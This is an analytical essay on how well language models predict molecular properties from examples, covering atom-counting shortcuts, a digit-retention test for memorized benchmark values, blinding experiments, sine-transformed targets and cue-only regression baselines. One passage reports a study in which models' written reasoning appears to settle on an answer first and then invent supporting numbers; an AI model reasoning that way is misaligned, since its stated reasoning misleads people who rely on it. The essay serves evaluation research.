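### Whether counting is a shortcut

Molecular weight is by definition a sum over atoms:

w = Σ nₑ mₑ

where nₑ is the number of atoms of element e and mₑ is the atomic mass of that element. Counting the atoms and adding their masses is therefore the correct method for this target. It works for every molecule, so it isn't a shortcut in any useful sense.

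Busch and colleagues give token counting as an example of the superficial cues that may explain the near-perfect scores. A longer molecule usually needs more tokens, and *MoleCode unlocks structural intelligence in large language models* (2026) models the number of input tokens as a linear function of the number of carbons. But one token can cover more than one atom. *Can Large Language Models Understand Molecules?* (2024) gives the example of CCS(=O)(=O)CCBr, in which a tokenizer reads the neighbouring carbon and sulfur, "CS", as one unit. Atoms also differ in weight, so ethane (CC) and iodomethane (CI) both have two characters but weigh 30.07 and 141.94.

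A third possibility, regression on character counts, lies between these two. Its coefficients would be close to the atomic masses, with an allowance for hydrogen, so a surface rule for molecular weight approaches the correct method as it improves.

The models could probably produce accurate atomic masses. When Busch and colleagues asked nine models from the GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 families for the atomic weights of 41 elements, 96% of the answers were correct to three significant digits. Counting atoms was harder for models of that period. In *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (Runcie, Deane and Imrie, 2025), GPT-4o counted the carbons in SMILES strings correctly only 4% of the time, while o3-mini, which works through a problem before answering, was right 70–92% of the time. Newer models are better at this. *Rethinking Molecular Text Representations for LLMs*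 (Raja, Morris and Chai, 2026) reports accuracies of 80–90% for counting atoms in SMILES across 16 models. *MolecularIQ* (2026), a set of chemistry tests for language models, has a separate task for counting hydrogens, most of which SMILES leaves out. A model that added up only the atoms written in the string would put ethanol's molecular weight at 40.02, which is 13% too low.

A model can count atoms poorly and still get an excellent score. Suppose the weights in a test set have a standard deviation of 100, and a model's errors are random with a standard deviation of 14, about the weight of one carbon and two hydrogens. The correlation between its predictions and the true weights would be 0.99, yet it could rarely get a weight exactly right. A "nearly perfect" result therefore means much less if the measure is correlation than if it is average error.

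By the same calculation, if the average weight is 350 and the model squares its imperfect estimates, the results still have a correlation of 0.99 with the true squares. So a steep decline on squared weights can't come from miscounting by a carbon or so. The model must have failed to recognize, calculate or write the squares. With the sine, errors of 14 units eliminate the correlation, so any approximate method would fail. It therefore matters which nonlinear function caused the decline, and a result averaged over all of them would hide this.

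### Findings that would separate the explanations

Predictions of the original, untransformed weights could already distinguish the three methods:

| Test | Counting characters | Regression on counts of each character | Adding known atomic masses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethane (CC) and iodomethane (CI), with no iodine in the examples | Same prediction for both | Iodomethane far too light | Both correct |
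| Cyclohexane (C1CCCCC1) and benzene (c1ccccc1) | Same prediction for both | Different, if the examples include both kinds of ring | Cyclohexane heavier by 6.05 |
| No examples in the prompt | Rough estimate at best | Rough estimate at best | Correct |
| Size of the errors | Any size, often large | Any size, mostly small | Close to the mass of whole atoms |

The last row needs only the predictions that a study has already collected. A model that adds masses but misses a hydrogen is wrong by 1.01, and one that misses a carbon but still counts its hydrogens is wrong by 12.01. A regression's errors should not cluster at these values. The pattern would be harder to see if the model makes several counting errors at once or rounds its answers.

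Joe and colleagues report none of these findings in their abstract. They present the decline under nonlinear transformations as the evidence for shortcuts, but a model that added atomic masses perfectly and did not account for the squaring would show the same decline as one that counted tokens.

Another useful experiment would be to give the model the molecular formula. Raja and colleagues compared nine text notations and found that InChI, which includes the formula (C9H8O4 for aspirin), was the best or joint best for counting atoms in 12 of their 16 models. If models given the formula still failed on squared weights, reading the structure would not be the cause, but if they recovered, the cause would be difficulty counting atoms.

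### What the baselines' robustness shows

The conventional models' results show that the transformed tasks were still learnable, at least where those models did well. The examples and inputs for those tasks must have contained enough information about the new target, so the transformations did not simply destroy the relation between molecules and numbers.

How much more it shows depends on what the conventional models received as input. Chemists usually give such models a fingerprint, which lists the fragments present in the molecule, or a set of descriptors calculated by software, and rarely the SMILES string. Aldeghi and colleagues used 16 descriptors, including molecular weight. A model that gets the weight as an input only has to learn the curve from w to g(w). For a smooth function like the square, this is easy even with a few dozen examples and requires no structural reasoning. A model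 that gets only RDKit's default fingerprint has to predict the same weight for octane and nonane, because their fingerprints are identical.

Some evidence suggests that this matters. In one of Aldeghi and colleagues' comparisons, the properties were combinations of descriptors, and the conventional models received descriptors as inputs. Roughness had almost no correlation with the error of a random forest, which combines many decision trees, but it still predicted the errors of the other four methods fairly well. Aldeghi and colleagues suggest that the random forest was better at ignoring the uninformative descriptors. If the conventional models in the molecular-weight study received the weight or the atom counts as inputs, their robustness would have a similar explanation.

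Unlike the language model, a conventional model also doesn't have to extract atom counts from text or write out the answer digit by digit, and it has no prior knowledge of molecular weight that could mislead it. We therefore can't infer from its success on a squared weight which of these differences caused the language model's errors.

Language models can sometimes predict a nonlinear target accurately. Busch and colleagues found that three strong models kept their accuracy under a sine-based transformation in a control experiment that used other properties and far longer prompts.

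A baseline that fails in the same way as the language models would be more informative than one that succeeds. If ridge regression on character counts lost accuracy on the same tasks as the language models and made its largest errors on the same molecules, that would be direct evidence that the models use a surface rule.

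## Experiments that hide the property name, the values and the molecule

Transforming the target hides the familiar values, but the prompt still contains the molecule and usually the name of the property. Busch and colleagues, whose affine transformation of target values was described earlier, hid the name, the values and the molecule in different combinations, a method called blinding. If a model predicts much worse when a piece of information is hidden, it was probably using that information.

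The experiments tested nine models: GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 in three sizes each, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash and Flash-Lite. The models predicted solubility, lipophilicity and atomization energy from standard datasets, all from before 2018. Solubility is given as the logarithm of how much of a substance dissolves in water, and atomization energy is the energy needed to break a molecule into separate atoms. Each prompt contained 0, 60 or 1,000 examples.

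### The six levels

Here are the levels, with solubility as the property:

| Level | Role in the prompt | Name of the property | Values | Molecule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemist | Solubility | Original | Name and SMILES |
| 2 | Chemist | A property "related to solubility" | Transformed | Name and SMILES |
| 3 | Chemist | "Molecular property" | Original | Name and SMILES |
| 4 | Chemist | "Molecular property" | Transformed | Name and SMILES |
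| 5 | Machine-learning model | "Sample property" | Original | Disguised string |
| 6 | Machine-learning model | "Sample property" | Transformed | Disguised string |

On the even-numbered levels, Busch and colleagues reversed the sign of every value and rescaled the results to run from 0 to 100. If the original values y run from y_min to y_max, the new target is an affine function of y:

t = 100 × (y_max − y) / (y_max − y_min)

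On levels 5 and 6 they also replaced the characters of the SMILES string with other characters, so that benzene's c1ccccc1, for example, became araaaaar. The new string no longer looks like chemistry, but it has the same length and the same pattern of repeated characters. A model that predicts from string length could therefore do equally well on every level. Blinding is a good test of whether a model uses prior knowledge, but a model could still score high on level 6 by using a surface cue.

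Level 5 removes the compound's name, the chemical vocabulary and the SMILES together, so a drop in performance there could come from losing any of them.

The main prompts instructed the model to take a weighted average of the values of similar molecules. A model that follows this instruction can't simply write down a value it remembers.

### A test for recalled values

To find out whether the models remembered the published values, Busch and colleagues asked for each one without giving any examples, then compared the answers digit by digit. Suppose the published solubility is −3.47. A model with a rough idea of the chemistry may well get the 3. If it doesn't know the exact value, its next digit is close to a guess and will be right about one time in ten. A model that remembers the value will get the 4 and the 7 as well. The detector therefore measures how many matches survive from one digit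 to the next:

R₂₁ = m₂ / m₁ and R₃₂ = m₃ / m₂

where m₁, m₂ and m₃ are the shares of answers that match to one, two and three significant digits. This survival rate, called retention, is about 10% by chance and close to 100% for recalled values.

Three control datasets show that the detector works. Models almost certainly saw the standard atomic weights and the boiling points listed on Wikipedia during training. They can't have seen the values in the third control, which measures how strongly molecules block a coronavirus enzyme, because it came out in 2025, after their training data ended. The results below combine all nine models:

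| Dataset | Median correlation | First to second digit (R₂₁) | Second to third digit (R₃₂) | All three digits right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic weights (41) | 1.00 | 99.9% | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| Boiling points (45) | 0.88 | 81.7% | 83.8% | 42.2% |
| Antiviral potency, 2025 | 0.37 | 9.3% | 11.3% | 0.13% |
| Solubility | 0.78 | 10.8% | 12.2% | 0.33% |
| Lipophilicity | 0.39 | 11.6% | 11.0% | 0.33% |
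| Atomization energy | 0.01 | 17.8% | 7.6% | 0.16% |

The results on the three benchmark datasets resemble those on the antiviral dataset, except for the 17.8% for atomization energy. That figure comes almost entirely from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the second digits in that dataset are unevenly distributed, which makes lucky matches more common. The effect disappears at the third digit, but it would have continued if it came from recall.

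Solubility shows why correlation alone is weak evidence of recall. Without any examples, the models' answers had a median correlation of 0.78 with the true values, but almost none were exactly right. The models could roughly distinguish molecules that dissolve well from those that don't. They may also have memorized some of the data imprecisely, which the detector can't find. A model that has memorized −3.47 as "about −3.6" gets the second digit wrong, just like one that estimates the value from the structure.

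The detector relies on memory being the only way to get the later digits right, so it would not work for molecular weight. A model that correctly adds up atomic masses would have a retention close to 100% and look as if it had memorized everything.

### What an affine map does to a remembered value

A model that has memorized a value can still use it after an affine map if it can infer the map. Suppose a set of boiling points runs from −50 to 350 °C, so the map from boiling point y to target t is t = 87.5 − y/4. Ethanol boils at 78 °C, but its target is 68, so a model that outputs the memorized 78 is wrong. The model can infer the map if it has also memorized the boiling points of two examples in the prompt. Water boils at 100 °C and appears as 62.5, while acetone boils at 56 °C and appears as 73.5. The target therefore rises by 11 as the boiling point falls by 44 degrees, or 0.25 per degree.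 Ethanol boils 22 degrees below water, so its target is 62.5 + 5.5 = 68.

Busch and colleagues applied all six levels to the 45 boiling points to find out how often models manage this. Each prompt gave 30 examples, and the models predicted the other 15 compounds. The researchers dropped the instruction to take a weighted average, which would have concealed recall. The averages over the nine models were:

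| Level | What the prompt hides | Correlation | All three digits right | Retention (R₂₁) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 0.97 | 61.1% | 87% |
| 2 | Original values | 0.60 | 10.2% | 52% |
| 3 | Property name | 0.85 | 51.4% | 83% |
| 4 | Property name and values | 0.40 | 2.1% | 27% |
| 5 | Property name and molecule | 0.41 | 0.4% | 18% |
| 6 | All three | 0.24 | 0.3% | 13% |

Hiding the name had little effect on recall, presumably because a list in which water has the value 100 reveals the property. Rescaling the values had a much larger effect, lowering the correlation from 0.97 to 0.60. This drop is hard to explain unless the models had relied on remembered values, because a line or a weighted average fitted to the 30 examples would have had the same correlation after rescaling.

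The averages hide large differences between models. At level 2, Gemini 2.5 Pro retained 74% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 79%, so they usually reconstructed the map at least approximately. Retention fell to zero for GPT-5 mini and GPT-4.1 nano. General ability doesn't fully explain the differences, because GPT-5 retained only 31% while the older GPT-4.1 retained 50%.

The atomic weights gave a similar result. Retention fell from 100% to 77% when Busch and colleagues rescaled the values, and to 31% when they also hid the name. An affine map therefore does little to prevent recall in a strong model, at least while the compounds are recognizable. Disguising the molecule strings as well reduced retention for the boiling points to about chance.

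### How much the models need chemical knowledge

On the three benchmarks, where the models had not memorized the values, blinding measures how much they depend on general chemical knowledge. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate model overall. With 1,000 examples, its correlations and their 95% intervals were:

| Level | Solubility | Lipophilicity | Atomization energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 (0.94–0.97) | 0.72 (0.62–0.81) | 0.68 (0.56–0.80) |
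| 2 | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) | 0.57 (0.41–0.71) | 0.71 (0.62–0.80) |
| 3 | 0.96 (0.95–0.97) | 0.65 (0.54–0.74) | 0.66 (0.53–0.78) |
| 4 | 0.96 (0.94–0.97) | 0.53 (0.39–0.65) | 0.75 (0.67–0.82) |
| 5 | 0.93 (0.90–0.96) | 0.42 (0.29–0.55) | 0.65 (0.54–0.75) |
| 6 | 0.93 (0.90–0.95) | 0.35 (0.22–0.48) | 0.71 (0.63–0.78) |

Performance on solubility barely changed. At level 6 the model had only disguised strings and rescaled numbers, so it must have learned the relation between them from the examples. But larger molecules tend to be less soluble, and the disguised strings still reveal roughly how large a molecule is. A simple regression on character counts did about as well as the language models at this level. Performance that survives blinding is therefore weaker evidence of robust reasoning than Busch and colleagues suggest.

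For lipophilicity, Gemini's correlation fell by half, GPT-5's fell by 0.40, and eight of the nine models did worse at level 6 than at level 1. This is fairly strong evidence that the models didn't rely only on surface cues here, because string length and character counts were still available at level 6 and models using only those should have kept their scores. The detector's results also make recall of exact values unlikely. The models apparently used what they had learned about which structures dissolve in fat. This may be as simple as an association between chlorine atoms and high values, which doesn't require working through the whole structure.

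Rescaling alone also seemed to lower the lipophilicity scores, from 0.72 to 0.57 between levels 1 and 2 and from 0.65 to 0.53 between levels 3 and 4. An affine rescaling shouldn't affect a rule fitted to the examples, so the model may also have been using what it had learned about normal lipophilicity values. Busch and colleagues tentatively attribute the drops to the range of the numbers, but the intervals overlap enough that the drops could be partly noise.

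### When less information helps

Gemini 2.5 Pro did not tend to get worse at predicting atomization energy as it got less information, and some other models improved a great deal. Gemini 2.5 Flash's correlation rose from 0.06 at level 1 to 0.44 at level 6. Almost all of that gain had appeared by level 4, where the model could still read the SMILES, so it didn't come from disguising the molecule. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini also did much better on the rescaled energies than on the original ones.

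The original numbers probably made the task harder. Chemists usually give atomization energy as a positive number, but this dataset lists values from about −500 to −2,500 kilocalories per mole. Without examples, models often answered with numbers around 100 or with the wrong sign. The affine map removed the minus sign, made the numbers smaller and made them look unfamiliar all at once, so we can't tell from this experiment which change helped. The result does show that an affine map can make a task easier for a language model, even though it makes no difference to least squares.

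Adding examples could also make predictions worse. In 19 of the 27 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation was lower with 60 examples than with none. The average drop was 0.04. With 1,000 examples, the correlation was higher than with 60 in 21 of the 27 combinations, by 0.11 on average. Busch and colleagues interpret this as a conflict between the examples and the model's prior knowledge, which 60 examples can disrupt but not replace. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite were generally still worse with 1,000 examples than with none.

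There is a simpler explanation for at least some of the drop. The prompt without examples asked only for a number, whereas the prompt with 60 examples told the model to average the values of similar molecules. A model with a good estimate might do worse because it followed that instruction. The choice of examples also matters. In a later experiment on seven newer models, Busch and colleagues found that every model's error on the antiviral dataset rose between 30 and 60 examples with one random selection of molecules, but no model's error rose with either of two other selections.

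A conflict with prior knowledge could still explain many of the results on transformed targets. If 60 examples can't override a model's vague prior about solubility, they may not override its exact prior about molecular weight either.

### The sine control

Because strong models can reconstruct an affine map, Busch and colleagues added a control with a non-monotonic function. They first rescaled each solubility to a number u between 0 and 1, then took a sine that completes two full cycles over that range:

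u = (y − y_min) / (y_max − y_min)

t = ½ × (sin(4πu) + 1) × 100

Molecules one-eighth and five-eighths of the way up the solubility range both get the value 100, and those at three-eighths and seven-eighths both get 0. The new targets correlate with the original solubilities at only about −0.19, so a model that output the true solubility, or anything proportional to it, would score a correlation of about 0.19 in absolute value.

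GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better than that. With 1,000 examples, their correlations ranged from 0.63 to 0.75 across levels 2, 4 and 6. A nearest-neighbour baseline, which averages the values of the most similar molecules, reached 0.49. Switching from the affine map to the sine lowered the baseline's correlation by 0.32 and usually lowered the language models' correlations by 0.17 to 0.23. GPT-5's correlation at level 4 instead rose from 0.68 to 0.73, but 0.68 was unusually low for that model.

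Some loss is inevitable, because the sine magnifies small errors. A prediction of solubility that is off by 5% of the range can be off by about 30 points out of 100 after the transformation. The formula for approximate cues given earlier provides a rough limit. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation s, as a fraction of the range, and the molecules are spread evenly over the cycles, the best possible correlation is

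e^(−(4πs)²/2)

This is 0.82 for errors of 5% and 0.68 for errors of 7%. So a model could apply the sine perfectly and still score about the same as these models because its solubility estimates were slightly off.

The result shows that the models didn't just write down remembered solubilities, but it doesn't rule out recall altogether. A model that recalled the solubilities of the example molecules could compare them with the transformed values, work out the two-wave curve and apply it to a new molecule. The 0.19 ceiling holds only for a model that doesn't do this. Level 6 provides stronger evidence against recall because it disguises the molecules as well, and the three models still scored 0.69, 0.63 and 0.70.

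It is less clear what the models did instead. Nearest-neighbour averaging is roughly the method the prompt prescribed, and the models beat it easily. Busch and colleagues conclude that the models used a better notion of similarity than the baseline's, which compares lists of molecular fragments. But a model could also estimate a smooth quantity from the characters and fit a curve to it, which would still be a shortcut, though an elaborate one. Nearest neighbours is therefore a rather weak baseline here, and a regression on character counts that could also fit a wave would be harder to beat.

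Newer models show only faint signs of copying from similar examples. A model that copied should be much more accurate on molecules that closely resemble one of the examples. In the later study of seven models, the rank correlation between a molecule's similarity to its closest example and the size of the error was typically −0.21 with 30 examples and −0.12 with the largest prompts. But the correlations for four conventional methods ranged from −0.37 to 0.15, so a weak relation is normal on these datasets.

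### Why the molecular-weight study found the opposite

In *Evaluating In-Context Learning in Large Language Models for Molecular Property Regression*, nonlinear transformations hurt the language models more than the conventional ones. In the sine control they hurt the language models less. The two experiments differ in almost every respect:

| | Molecular-weight study | Sine control |
|---|---|---|
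| Property | Molecular weight, which follows exactly from the formula | Solubility, which chemists measure |
| Score before the nonlinear function | Nearly perfect | Correlations of 0.68–0.96 |
| Examples in the prompt | Far fewer than 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Language models | Seven | The three flagship models out of nine |
| Functions | Part of a set of 56 transformed tasks | One sine with two cycles |
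| Conventional comparison | Machine-learning baselines | Nearest-neighbour averaging |

The number of examples is probably the most important difference. With 1,000 examples there are about 500 for each cycle of the sine, so a model can learn how the values rise and fall without inferring the function. With 30 there are 15 per cycle, and the model also has to learn how the molecules relate to the numbers. The drop at 60 examples suggests that prior knowledge is most harmful when there are this few examples.

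The property matters because a wrong expectation misleads a model more when it is precise. A model that can recall or calculate a molecule's exact weight can give that as its answer, which is wrong once the weights are squared. With solubility, the model starts with only a rough estimate, so it is more likely to use the examples.

The choice of models could easily change the outcome. On the rescaled boiling points, retention at level 2 ranged from zero to 79% across models. If Busch and colleagues had run the sine control on all nine models, the average decline might have been much larger. The seven models in the other study may have included weaker ones, which would lower the average.

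The prompt also affects whether a model writes a remembered number. Telling the model to average the values of similar molecules discourages this, and averaging works fairly well for any function that changes slowly. A prompt that only lists examples doesn't discourage it, so a model shown squared weights might answer with an ordinary weight, an error that a better prompt could prevent.

Sine tasks also differ in how fast the function oscillates, which can make them manageable or almost impossible. A sine with two cycles over molecular weights from 46.07 to 285.34 would repeat about every 120 units, so a model with typical errors of 14 units in the weight could still reach a correlation of about 0.76. The plain sine of the weight in radians oscillates much faster, and the same errors would leave no correlation.

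The comparison also depends on the strength of the conventional models. Nearest-neighbour averaging fits curved functions poorly, as the alkane example showed. A stronger conventional model, such as a random forest, might have outperformed the language models on the sine control too.

No experiment has yet changed only one of these things. The easiest experiment would be to repeat the sine control with 60 examples and a stronger conventional model. If the language models then predicted less accurately than that model, the two studies would agree, and the molecular-weight result would look more like an effect of having too few examples than a sign of a particular shortcut.

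### What newer models change

OpenAI and Google have since replaced all nine models, and a newer study has already changed the finding about recall. *Molecular Déjà Vu* (Busch, Tacke and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 12 datasets. On five of the datasets, more than half of the models reproduced published values, while recall appeared only in isolated cases on the other seven.

Solubility is now among the memorized datasets. In October 2026, Busch and colleagues ran the detector on seven newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and it flagged six of them on solubility. Sonnet 5.5 reproduced 37% of the solubilities to three digits, and GPT-6 Astra reproduced 19%. Each of the nine older models had reproduced less than 1%. The detector flagged none of the seven newer models on lipophilicity or on the antiviral dataset.

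Recall changed how the models responded to examples. Sonnet 5.5's typical error on solubility was 0.30 with 30 examples and 0.29 with 976, so the extra examples barely helped. Over the same range, the error of TabPFN, the network pre-trained on artificial tables, fell from 0.97 to 0.51. However, an error that stays flat as examples are added doesn't prove recall, because GLM 5.3 Flash, the one model without detectable recall, also stayed flat, at a much higher error of about 0.73.

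Comparing molecules gives clearer evidence that memory reduces errors. Busch and colleagues compared 63 molecules whose solubility at least one model had reproduced with 50 whose solubility no model had reproduced. For the four models that recalled the most, errors were 1.9 to 2.4 times as large on the second group as on the first. TabPFN can't have memorized any solubilities, but its errors were still 1.3 times as large on the second group, so those molecules are somewhat harder to predict even without memory. The rest of the gap is probably due to memory.

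More reasoning seems to make recall more likely. In *Molecular Déjà Vu*, the detector flagged the same experiments 89% more often at the higher of two reasoning settings than at the lowest. But models can also recall values without written reasoning. In the October study, Sonnet 5.5 wrote out no reasoning and still recalled more solubilities than any other model. On the three datasets without recall, the reasoning setting made little consistent difference to accuracy.

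Disguising the molecules has also become less reliable. On the most heavily memorized datasets, Busch and colleagues found that the strongest models sometimes still recognized disguised SMILES strings when the original values appeared beside them. A character substitution preserves the pattern of each string, and familiar numbers help to identify the molecules. When the disguise did suppress recall, the models' errors became more similar in relative terms, so differences in what they had memorized had accounted for part of the gap between them.

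The October study used only real property names and values, so it doesn't show how these newer models respond to the six levels or to the sine. Busch and colleagues expect conflicts between knowledge and examples to fade as models improve. Some indirect support comes from the three datasets without recall, where all seven newer models became more accurate with more examples, by 8% to 37% between the smallest and largest prompts.

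A repeat of the sine control would need a property other than solubility. A model that has memorized a third of the solubility values has enough points to reconstruct the two waves, and could then predict transformed values partly from memory. Lipophilicity and the antiviral data are better candidates for now.

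## Surface-cue baselines and matched inputs

A model that predicts well from a disguised string may still be relying on a surface cue such as character count. Researchers can check this with a baseline that uses only the cue, or by comparing the model's predictions for molecules that share the cue but differ in structure.

### What character counts can predict

Busch and colleagues fitted two cue-only regressions and scored them on the same 150 test molecules as the language models. One regression used the number of atoms of each element. The other used the number of times each character appears in the SMILES string, so benzene's c1ccccc1 becomes six c's and two 1's. Both used ridge regression. For the characters, the prediction is

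b₀ + Σ b_c n_c

where n_c is the count of character c and b_c is its fitted coefficient. The formula ignores the order of the characters, so it has to give CCO (ethanol) and COC (dimethyl ether) the same value.

Here are the correlations with the true values, next to those of nearest-neighbour averaging and Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Method | Examples | Solubility | Lipophilicity | Atomization energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
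| Element counts | 60 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| Element counts | 1,000 | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| Character counts | 60 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.88 |
| Character counts | 1,000 | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Nearest neighbours, best setting | 1,000 | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| Gemini, name, values and molecule hidden | 1,000 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| Gemini, nothing hidden | 1,000 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.68 |

Busch and colleagues conclude that no language model clearly beats the regression on character counts when the prompt hides everything. Gemini comes closest on solubility, scoring 0.93 against the regression's 0.89. Gemini's 95% interval starts at 0.90, but the regression's score is also uncertain because it too comes from only 150 molecules.

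A high score on solubility is weak evidence of structural reasoning, because element counts alone reach 0.84 even with 60 examples. Lipophilicity is a much better test. Neither regression gets above 0.43 on it, so Gemini's 0.72 with nothing hidden must come from something else.

The character counts predict atomization energy far better than Gemini does, whatever the prompt hides. They also do much better than the element counts, probably because characters such as the equals sign and the ring digits indicate how many hydrogens a molecule lacks. Gemini was therefore not making full use of the surface cues available to it.

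### Equal scores from different methods

A language model that scores the same as a cue-only regression isn't necessarily using the same cues. On atomization energies, nearest-neighbour averaging scored 0.67, element counts 0.68 and the fully blinded Gemini 0.71. Averaging over similar molecules is quite different from adding up a contribution for each atom, yet the two methods score almost the same, so Gemini's similar score doesn't establish whether it uses either one.

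If two sets of predictions each have a correlation of r with the target, their correlation with each other can be anywhere from 2r² − 1 to 1. The range is 0.58 to 1 for r = 0.89 and −0.68 to 1 for r = 0.40. Two methods that both score 0.40 on lipophilicity could therefore tend to disagree about which molecules have high values.

Comparing the predictions molecule by molecule is more informative. If both methods correlate with the measured values at r = 0.89 and their errors are unrelated, their predictions should correlate with each other at about r², or 0.79. A clearly higher correlation means that they tend to be wrong about the same molecules in the same direction, which would be evidence of a shared method, though not proof. Measured solubilities contain laboratory errors, which push both methods' apparent errors the same way. Molecular weight doesn't have this problem because its true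 values are exact.

### Would a character-based predictor survive the sine?

In the sine control, three language models predicted a two-cycle sine wave of solubility with correlations of 0.63 to 0.75, compared with 0.49 for nearest-neighbour averaging. Busch and colleagues did not run the character-count baseline on this task. A plain ridge regression on those counts would probably do badly, since a wave is not a sum of character contributions. But a predictor could estimate solubility from the characters and then apply the wave to its estimate, and we can roughly calculate how well that would do.

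Let u be the true solubility, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and let û be the estimate from the characters. Suppose u = û + ε, where the error ε is normally distributed around zero with standard deviation s and is unrelated to û. Then

sin(4πu) = sin(4πû) cos(4πε) + cos(4πû) sin(4πε)

Averaged over the errors, sin(4πε) is zero, because positive and negative errors cancel. The average of cos(4πε) is e^(−(4πs)²/2). The best prediction of the wave is therefore

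e^(−(4πs)²/2) × sin(4πû)

If the molecules are spread evenly over the cycles, sin(4πu) and sin(4πû) both have a variance of ½, and their covariance is ½ e^(−(4πs)²/2). Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the correlation, which is the limit used earlier for the language models:

r_sine = e^(−(4πs)²/2)

Busch and colleagues don't report s, the standard deviation of the errors, for the character counts, but it can be estimated from their other results. It equals the standard deviation of the solubilities times √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation before the sine. For nearest-neighbour averaging, the correlation fell from 0.81 to 0.49 after the sine. Putting 0.49 into the formula for the correlation after the sine gives s = 0.095. Since √(1 − 0.81²) is 0.586, the solubilities have a standard deviation of about 0.095 / 0.586 = 0.16 of their range. For the character counts, √(1 − 0.89²)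 is 0.456, so s is about 0.07. Their correlation with the sine target would then be about 0.68, or 0.65 without rounding s.

This is a back-of-the-envelope estimate and not an experimental result. One check is to apply the same calculation to the language models, whose scores on the sine are known. These are the results with the name, values and molecule all hidden:

| Predictor | Before the sine | After the sine, by the formula | After the sine, measured |
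|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Character counts plus the wave | 0.89 | 0.65 | – |

The formula's prediction is about right for Gemini and too low by 0.11 or 0.12 for the GPT models. The most likely cause is the nearest-neighbour result used to set the spread. That method averages the transformed values directly, which adds further errors, so the calculation may overstate s for everything else. A few very large errors could also explain the gap, because they lower an ordinary correlation more than the correlation with a wave. The assumption that solubilities are evenly spread matters much less, since the result changes by less than 3% if they are instead normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.16.

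The estimate is also too generous because the examples in the sine control include only transformed values, so a character-based predictor would have to find the character coefficients and the wave together. This seems feasible with 1,000 examples, but it would reduce accuracy somewhat.

A predictor that uses only character counts could plausibly match the fully blinded language models on the sine. The control is therefore weak evidence that the models used anything beyond the characters.

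### Predicting a model's answers from cues

A cue-only model can also predict the language model's answers instead of the true values. This tests more directly how the language model reaches its answers, because a shortcut should explain its mistakes as well as its correct answers.

In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten open models, with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, questions such as which of two rivers is longer. The questions covered ten kinds of quantity, including city populations, mountain heights and atomic numbers. The researchers also asked each model for the two numbers separately. A model might put the Nile at 6,650 km and the Danube at 2,850 km and still answer that the Danube is longer.

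The models' comparisons often contradicted their own numbers. Ranking the items by a model's numbers was consistently more accurate than asking the model to compare them. Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B predicted numbers more accurately than some much bigger models but compared items less accurately, so a lack of knowledge can't explain their comparison errors.

Lehmann and colleagues examined three cues: which item the question mentions first, which is more popular (judged by page views), and which has a name that tends to occur near words like "longest". In ordinary data these cues are tangled up with the truth, since people look up Mount Everest because it is the tallest mountain. The researchers therefore built a balanced set of questions. Each cue pointed to the right answer in exactly half of them, and so did the model's own numbers. All 16 combinations of the four were equally common. They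 then calculated a risk ratio for each cue:

RR = P(correct | cue favours the right answer) / P(correct | cue favours the wrong answer)

A ratio of 1 means that the cue makes no difference. Order had the largest effect of the three cues in every model. Its ratio was almost 2 for Qwen3-1.7B, which means that the model was nearly twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position it tended to choose. The ratios were about 1.1 to 1.25 for popularity and about 1.05 to 1.15 for nearby words. The ratio for the model's own numbers rose with model size, to around 1.5 in the largest models.

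A logistic regression, a simple statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, then used only the cues to predict which item the language model would choose. It predicted the smallest models' choices better than those models' own numbers did. For larger models, the numbers were the better predictor, although the cues remained competitive.

The largest models also seemed to choose sensibly between the two methods. Lehmann and colleagues examined questions where a model's numbers and the cues implied different answers. In the 32-billion-parameter models, the gap between the two stated numbers was on average 0.79 standard deviations larger when the model followed the numbers than when it followed the cues. For the 1-billion-parameter models, the difference was 0.04. Numbers are safest to use when they are far apart, because even rough estimates then give the right order. The large models also relied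 more on cues when their numbers were inaccurate, but models with 7 or 8 billion parameters did not.

Letting the Qwen3 models reason step by step raised the accuracy of the comparisons by 5 to 9 percentage points, and their agreement with the models' own numbers by nearly as much. But in many of the cases where the researchers read the written reasoning, the model appeared to settle on an answer first and then produce numbers to support it.

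These models are small by current standards, and choosing between two items is easier than predicting a value. But the study shows that a model can have the right number without using it, which is one possible explanation for the drop on transformed weights. A similar experiment could ask a model for each molecule's ordinary weight, then check whether its answers on the squared task are closer to the squares of those weights or to the predictions of a cue-only regression.

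### Molecules with matched strings

Balancing the cues is harder with molecules, because length and weight go together in almost any collection. A simple alternative is to choose pairs that match on one feature and differ on another:

| Pair | What is the same | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Propane (CCC) and bromomethane (CBr) | Length, 3 characters | Weight: 44.10 and 94.94 |
| Toluene (Cc1ccccc1) and phenol (Oc1ccccc1) | Length, 9 characters | Solubility (logarithm): −1.98 and −0.82 |
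| 1-Butanol (CCCCO) and diethyl ether (CCOCC) | Count of every character | Boiling point: 118 °C and 35 °C |

A model that uses only string length has to predict the same weight for propane and bromomethane. It must also predict the same squared weight for both, even though the true values are 1,945 and 9,013, because transforming the target doesn't change the strings. Pairs like this are a useful addition to a transformed task because we can see whether the model distinguishes the two molecules without knowing how it handles the function.

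The right pair of molecules depends on the target property. Toluene and phenol are almost useless for testing molecular weight because their weights are so close, at 92.14 and 94.11. They work well for solubility because phenol is about 14 times as soluble as toluene, according to the values in the table, which come from the sample prompt that Busch and colleagues provide.

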